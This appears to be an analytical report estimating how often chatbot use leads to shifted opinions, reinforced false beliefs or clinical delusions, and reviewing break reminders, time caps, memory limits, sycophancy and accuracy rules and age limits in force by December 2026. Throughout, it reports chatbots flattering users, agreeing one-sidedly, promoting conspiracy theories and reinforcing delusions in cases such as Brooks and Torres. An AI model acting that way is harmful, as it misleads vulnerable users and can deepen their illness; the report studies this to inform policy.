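Every collection of known cases is tiny by comparison. Morrin and colleagues found clear delusions in 102 of the 185 reports they analysed, and the hospital searches in Tennessee and Denmark found a few dozen patients between them. That many people could easily have become psychotic while using a chatbot by coincidence. But the calculation doesn't rule out that chatbots caused some of these cases or affected how ill people became. Finding out whether there are extra cases would require counting all first episodes among chatbot users and comparing the total with the expected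 number, which nobody has done.

National statistics can't yet show how many users are affected. The Ontario study followed 12.2 million people and found that new diagnoses of psychotic disorders rose by 60% among those aged 14 to 20 between 1997 and 2023, according to HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026). The increase averaged about 1.8% a year, nearly all of it came before people had chatbots, and researchers haven't identified its causes. If chatbots added cases at Alexander's strict rate of 1 per 100,000, they would raise the incidence found by Jongsma and colleagues by less than 4%. The existing trend in this age group would produce a similar change in two or three years.

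### A range for each outcome

The available figures support only wide ranges, and each relies on assumptions that could be wrong.

| Outcome | Regular users affected in a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of opinion | 28% to nearly all | At least one conversation in which the chatbot favours one side |
| Confident false belief that a chatbot reinforced | 0.1% to 5% | Signs appear in 1% to 50% of an affected user's conversations |
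| New clinical delusion caused by a chatbot | 0 to 0.01% | Friends notice most cases, and about half of people use chatbots |

The lower figure for opinions is the minimum share of participants who moved towards a conspiracy theory in the single-conversation experiments. Over a year of regular use, most people will probably change their minds slightly about something, often for the better.

The range for confident false beliefs uses Anthropic's 0.048%, the closest published measure, and the middle rows of the clustering table. That percentage includes mundane mistakes, such as certainty about a partner's motives. It was measured on Claude in late 2025, so the rate for a more sycophantic model or a companion app could be higher. Beliefs like Brooks's, which take over someone's life for weeks, are presumably much rarer. Alexander's respondents noticed signs of AI psychosis in only about 1 person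 in 8,000.

For clinical delusions, the upper figure of 10 per 100,000 comes from doubling Alexander's rate of 1 in 21,000, assuming that half of the people his respondents knew use chatbots. Counting every new psychosis in his survey as caused by a chatbot makes this estimate generous, though including any cases that friends didn't notice would raise it. The lower figure is zero because none of these counts shows that a chatbot caused a psychosis that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The true rate is probably above zero, since chatbots can change beliefs and keep people awake, and sleep loss can trigger mania.

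The upper figure gives a number needed to harm of 10,000, which would mean 120,000 new cases a year among 1.2 billion users. Alexander's strict rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 12,000 a year.

These rates suggest that chatbots shift liability much less than the 0.5 standard deviations used earlier to illustrate the threshold model. With a baseline of one ill person in a thousand, an average shift of about 0.03 standard deviations would produce 10 extra cases per 100,000. However, most users could shift almost not at all, while people who talk to a chatbot all day shift much more than the average.

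### Why the counts fit both hypotheses

A rate of 10 cases per 100,000 users fits either hypothesis, as does the number needed to harm in the four-week trial. One user in a hundred might face a 1% risk and the rest none, or every user might face a 0.01% risk.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know how risk changes with use among people with no earlier signs of illness. OpenAI's figures cover one week and don't distinguish new symptoms from old ones. Anthropic's researchers looked at each conversation separately, and the company says studying users over time would be useful. Alexander's respondents reported what they knew about a friend's past but not how many hours the friend had spent with a chatbot.

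Following individual users would help, but companies could also rule out reverse causation by randomly assigning users to different versions of a model. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but it didn't report whether fewer users later showed signs of psychosis or mania. If the chatbot's replies contribute to these symptoms, fewer users assigned to the better version should develop them. Under the fixed-subgroup hypothesis, the whole difference should occur among people whose vulnerability could be measured beforehand.

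Such a comparison could detect small effects. If each version had 10 million users and 0.07% of them were flagged in a week, each group would have about 7,000 flagged users, enough to detect a relative difference of 5%. Together, the groups would make up less than 2% of ChatGPT's users.

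## Limits on exposure and on model behaviour

If chatbots harm only a fixed group of people, the sensible policy is to find and protect that group, because limits on everyone else would burden them without preventing any harm. If risk instead rises with exposure for people in general, it makes more sense to limit how long all users talk to chatbots or to change how chatbots reply to them.

The choice also depends on the size of each group, because a small risk in a very large group can produce more cases than a large risk in a small group.

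### The prevention paradox

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made this argument about heart disease in the 1980s. People with very high cholesterol run the highest risk, but more heart attacks happen to people with moderate levels, because there are many more of them. Lowering everyone's cholesterol slightly can therefore prevent more heart attacks than treating only those with the highest levels, even though few people benefit much. Rose called this the prevention paradox.

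Here is the same argument with invented numbers for chatbots. Out of a million users, 10,000 are heavy users, and a chatbot causes a delusion in 1 in 1,000 of them each year. The other 990,000 are light users with a risk of 1 in 20,000. The expected numbers of cases are

10,000 / 1,000 = 10 among heavy users, and

990,000 / 20,000 = 49.5 among light users.

That is about 6 cases per 100,000 users, within the range of 0 to 10 that the published counts allow. Halving the heavy users' risk would prevent 5 cases. Cutting everyone's risk by a fifth would prevent about 12 (0.2 × 59.5).

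Other inputs reverse the result.

| Heavy users' risk | Light users' risk | Heavy users' share of cases | Prevented by halving heavy users' risk | Prevented by cutting everyone's risk by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 17% | 5 | 12 |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 20,000 | 40% | 17 | 17 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 67% | 50 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 67% | 5 | 3 |

The measure for heavy users prevents more cases if heavy users account for more than 0.2/0.5 = 40% of all cases, but nobody knows their actual share.

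All 50 of the light users who become ill could belong to a vulnerable group, and a limit on heavy use would not affect them. Screening might find some of them. But the questionnaire in the earlier screening example was reasonably accurate and still missed two-thirds of cases, so even perfect protection for the people it flagged would prevent only about a third.

However, the general measure restricts about 84,000 people for each case it prevents, compared with 2,000 for the measure aimed at heavy users, and it lowers a light user's risk by only 1 in 100,000. A limit on everyone is therefore worth having only if it places almost no burden on each person. Stopping a chatbot from inventing evidence probably meets that standard, but cutting short a lonely person's conversations doesn't.

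### Rules in force by December 2026

Most lawmakers have chosen to protect a particular group, children, who are easier to identify than people prone to delusions.

| Rule | Who it covers | Limit on exposure | Limit on the chatbot's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, since November 2025 | All users | Notice every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | Must direct suicidal users to crisis services |
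| California's SB 243, signed October 2025 | Mainly users known to be minors | Break reminder every three hours | Safeguards against suicide content for everyone, and against sexual content for minors |
| China, since July 2026 | All users, with stricter rules for minors | Reminder every two hours; time-limit settings for minors | No excessive catering to users; no virtual partners or relatives for minors |
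| New York, from January 2027 | Minors and anyone who hasn't passed an age check | None | No flattery, claimed emotions or claimed relationships |

None of these four rules stops an adult from talking to a chatbot all night.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires New York's three-hour notice. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* puts the penalty for breaking that law at up to $15,000 a day. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025) lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But its break reminder applies only if the company knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. From July 2027, companies must also report how often they refer users to crisis services, which will provide some information about suicide risk but none about delusions.

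California has since gone further. The bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 limit chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that developers must also assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

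China's rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. The full text, available in Japanese translation as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires the two-hour reminder for everyone, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links it to users who show signs of dependence. A law dean quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) expects the rules to discourage companies from maximising engagement. The largest fine is only about $30,000, but regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service.

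New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), goes furthest in regulating intensity. It bars companies from offering features it lists as "unsafe" unless they have established that the user is an adult. The restricted chatbot is therefore the default for everyone, including adults who refuse an age check.

The same law covers nearly any conversational AI, with exceptions such as customer-service bots that can't discuss other topics. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would cover homework tools and coding assistants. But there is a good argument for broad coverage if the aim is to prevent delusions, because Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both used ChatGPT, a general assistant. China's rules, by contrast, exclude work assistants and question-answering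 services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

Lawsuits may affect adults as well. Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, Levy reports. Florida had sued in June. The complaints also include allegations that ChatGPT encourages delusions, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

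### Break reminders

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had added gentle reminders to take breaks during long ChatGPT sessions. It introduced them alongside several other changes and did not report their effect separately, so the best evidence on break reminders comes from other products.

Gambling companies have used similar prompts for years. In a 2019 trial, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring prompted customers of an online gambling site to set a deposit limit. These customers were more likely to set one than customers who got no prompt, but the two groups lost about the same amount of money. Screen-time limits on phones have done better. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song reported in 2022 that letting people cap their own screen time cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%.

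These results may not carry over to delusional spirals, because many social media users would like to cut down, while a man who thinks he has made a great mathematical discovery, as Brooks did, would not. A reminder every three hours would also have interrupted Torres only five times a day when he was using the chatbot for 16 hours.

The first reminder, which appears after three hours, may also come too late. At one exchange a minute, it would arrive after 180 exchanges. In Chandra and colleagues' model, an undecided user can become 99% sure of a falsehood in as few as twelve replies, and influence in the donated chat logs levels off after about a dozen turns.

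New York's notice is meant to remind users that the AI isn't human, but few of these users seem to have thought it was. Ms. A, who thought she could reach her dead brother, had a firm understanding of how language models work. Users who believe that an AI has become conscious also already accept that it isn't human.

### Hard time caps

A cap that people can't get around does more than a reminder. In a 2018 trial by Hunt, Marx and colleagues, students who limited Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to 10 minutes each a day became less lonely and depressed over three weeks than students who carried on as usual. The closest AI equivalent is the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely. Participants in both trials knew they were cutting down and may have expected to feel better. Neither trial shows that a cap prevents false beliefs.

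Compulsory caps are hard to enforce. In 2019, China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues analysed more than seven billion hours of play and in 2023 reported no fall in heavy gaming. Their data didn't separate minors from adults, so they could have missed a change among minors. A chatbot user could evade a cap by opening another account or switching chatbots.

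The best argument for a daily cap is that it protects sleep, since sleep loss made people much more compliant in an experiment and can trigger mania. For protecting sleep, though, the time of day matters more than the total. A two-hour cap would allow someone to chat from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. but would restrict a housebound man who chats for four hours every afternoon and may sleep well. A nightly cut-off would target the problem more directly, though nobody has tested one for chatbots.

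The housebound man would also lose the most from a daily cap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* cites a Stanford study of young adults who used a companion chatbot, in which 3% said it had at least temporarily stopped them from thinking about suicide. They could be wrong about the cause, but a cap might be dangerous if it cut off someone who was having suicidal thoughts. A cap would also intrude on adults who simply enjoy the conversation, which is hard to justify when the risk is 1 in 20,000.

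One Chinese rule limits exposure with almost no burden on users. When someone asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly and may not prolong it to keep them there.

### Session resets and memory limits

A reset starts the conversation again with nothing carried over. It should affect the chatbot more than the user, because it removes the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, which were the main influence on its later delusional messages in the donated logs. The user still holds the belief and may reintroduce it immediately, much as one user in those logs kept restoring the chatbot's personality.

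A reset can also do harm. If a chatbot has spent an hour questioning a user's delusion, the reset erases that progress. Nobody has tested resets on people at risk.

New York's new law bars chatbots from using personal or health information that a minor revealed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory of earlier conversations had few effects. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, relationship-seeking chatbots were still rated 13 points more personalised than relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing memory may therefore leave much of users' feeling that the chatbot knows them.

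The rule could backfire in the cases that matter most. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been hearing voices, the chatbot can't take this into account on Tuesday when she asks whether her teacher is sending her secret messages.

### Why "half the warmth" is an unsafe rule

A rule requiring every company to halve the warmth of its chatbot could help one company's users and harm another's. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at an intensity of 0.5, where 1 was the warmest setting. Halving the warmth of a chatbot set at 1 would therefore move it to the setting at which people became most attached. Halving it from the 2025 median of 0.28 to 0.14 would probably reduce attachment.

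"Half" is also poorly defined, because zero on this scale is the ordinary behaviour of one particular model rather than an absence of warmth, and the coldest setting was −1. Moving from 1 to 0.5 would also strengthen attachment while weakening the belief that AI is conscious, which rose linearly with intensity.

A much colder chatbot would avoid the peak, and its users might miss the warmth less than companies fear. Participants found warm and cold chatbots about equally helpful and came to find the cold ones more engaging over the month. Warm chatbots did improve people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but this advantage faded. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot at the end, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

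For some outcomes, the subject of the conversation mattered more than the chatbot's warmth. Participants' reliance on the chatbot was 8.6 points higher when they discussed their emotional lives rather than policy, but only 2.7 points higher when the chatbot was relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding. However, banning emotional topics would remove what many people use companions for.

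### Less agreement

Reducing sycophancy has better support than reducing warmth, because one-sided replies leave out the evidence that would correct a mistake. But in Chandra and colleagues' model, a convinced user keeps getting surer as long as more than about 17% of replies are sycophantic. Halving the rate from 60% to 30% would mean fewer users spiral into false beliefs, but those already convinced would stay convinced if they kept talking to the same bot.

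Users may not welcome a less sycophantic model, since people tend to prefer sycophantic ones and could switch to a competitor. A chatbot that automatically disagreed would be no better, because it would undermine true beliefs along with false ones.

Rules on model behaviour are hard to write. New York's new law prohibits "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that the law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Even clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

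### Accuracy rules and safer models

Requiring models to be accurate probably offers the most benefit relative to its drawbacks. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, this rule reduced GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, though selectively chosen facts could still mislead people.

Fiction is the main difficulty in limiting model behaviour. Novelists need a chatbot that can make things up, but one user in the donated logs was writing a screenplay when they fell in love with a character the chatbot played, and Ms. A asked ChatGPT for "magical realism energy". A rule that exempted fiction might not have protected either of them, but applying the rule to fiction as well would make the chatbot much less useful to the many people who can tell fiction from reality.

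Another approach is to switch to a safer model when a conversation becomes worrying, as OpenAI now does for some sensitive conversations. In the company's own tests on difficult mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 met its standards 92% of the time, up from 27% for the previous version. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Neither result shows how the replies affected users.

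Routing depends on detecting the right conversations, and false alarms can easily outnumber real cases when a condition is rare. False alarms matter little if they only make the model more careful, but they matter much more if the company contacts someone's family, as China's rules require when a user shows clear signs of suicidal intent. Users also lose some privacy through detection. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that companies that look for mental health crises may have to keep chat logs and draw sensitive conclusions about the people in them.

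### Age limits

Character.AI has one of the strictest company policies. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November, and it limited those chats to two hours a day until then. Lawmakers have been more hesitant about complete bans. California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill, AB 1064, that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the bots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. He said the bill might amount to a total ban for minors.

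The main trials enrolled adults, so there is hardly any experimental evidence on how chatbots change children's beliefs. But protecting children can be justified without showing that they are more susceptible than adults, because children have less freedom to judge risks for themselves in most areas of life. The objection that a limit is paternalistic is also weak when the user is 13.

An age limit would also have missed most of the best-documented cases. Torres, Brooks, Ms. A and the Danish man who developed mania were all adults. Psychotic disorders often begin in early adulthood, when a limit at 18 would no longer apply.

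Age checks burden adults too, because they have to prove that they are adults. New York's new law tries to limit this burden by requiring companies to offer more than one method, including one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous. Companies must then delete the information, apart from anything they need to keep for legal reasons. A user's word is enough to establish that they are a child, but not that they are an adult.

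### Why no study supports a particular number of hours

The two-hour and three-hour intervals in these laws aren't based on a measured dose-response curve. Participants in the month-long trials used chatbots for minutes a day, so a two-hour cap would probably have affected none of them. Surveys and health records include much heavier users but can't rule out reverse causation.

Results from a trial of short conversations can't simply be extrapolated either, because the benefit of cutting use depends on the shape of the curve relating use to harm. In the liability-threshold example, current use adds 0.5 to everyone's liability and causes about 380 extra cases per 100,000 people. The table shows how many of those cases each of two cuts in use would prevent if the curve were a straight line, if it flattened out like the curve for repeated statements, or if all the harm began at 60% of current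 use.

| Shape of the curve | Cases prevented by a fifth less use | Cases prevented by half the use |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 32% | 67% |
| Logarithmic | 11% | 32% |
| Single step at 60% of current use | 0% | 100% |

If harm began at a single threshold of use, a cap would prevent every case if set slightly below that threshold and none if set slightly above it. The relationship between use and effect may also differ by outcome. A chatbot can shift someone's opinion in five minutes, while harm from lost sleep takes at least a night.

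Hours are a crude measure of exposure because they don't capture the number or content of messages. In two hours with a chatbot, one person might exchange 20 messages about a recipe and another might exchange 200 about a secret mission.

To find a defensible cap on use, researchers would have to randomly assign different caps to people who already use chatbots for hours a day. With about 390 people per cap, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in how firmly people held a belief. Detecting a fall in delusions from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would take about 47,000 heavy users per cap. No university could easily recruit that many, but OpenAI has about 12 million heavy users if they make up 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.
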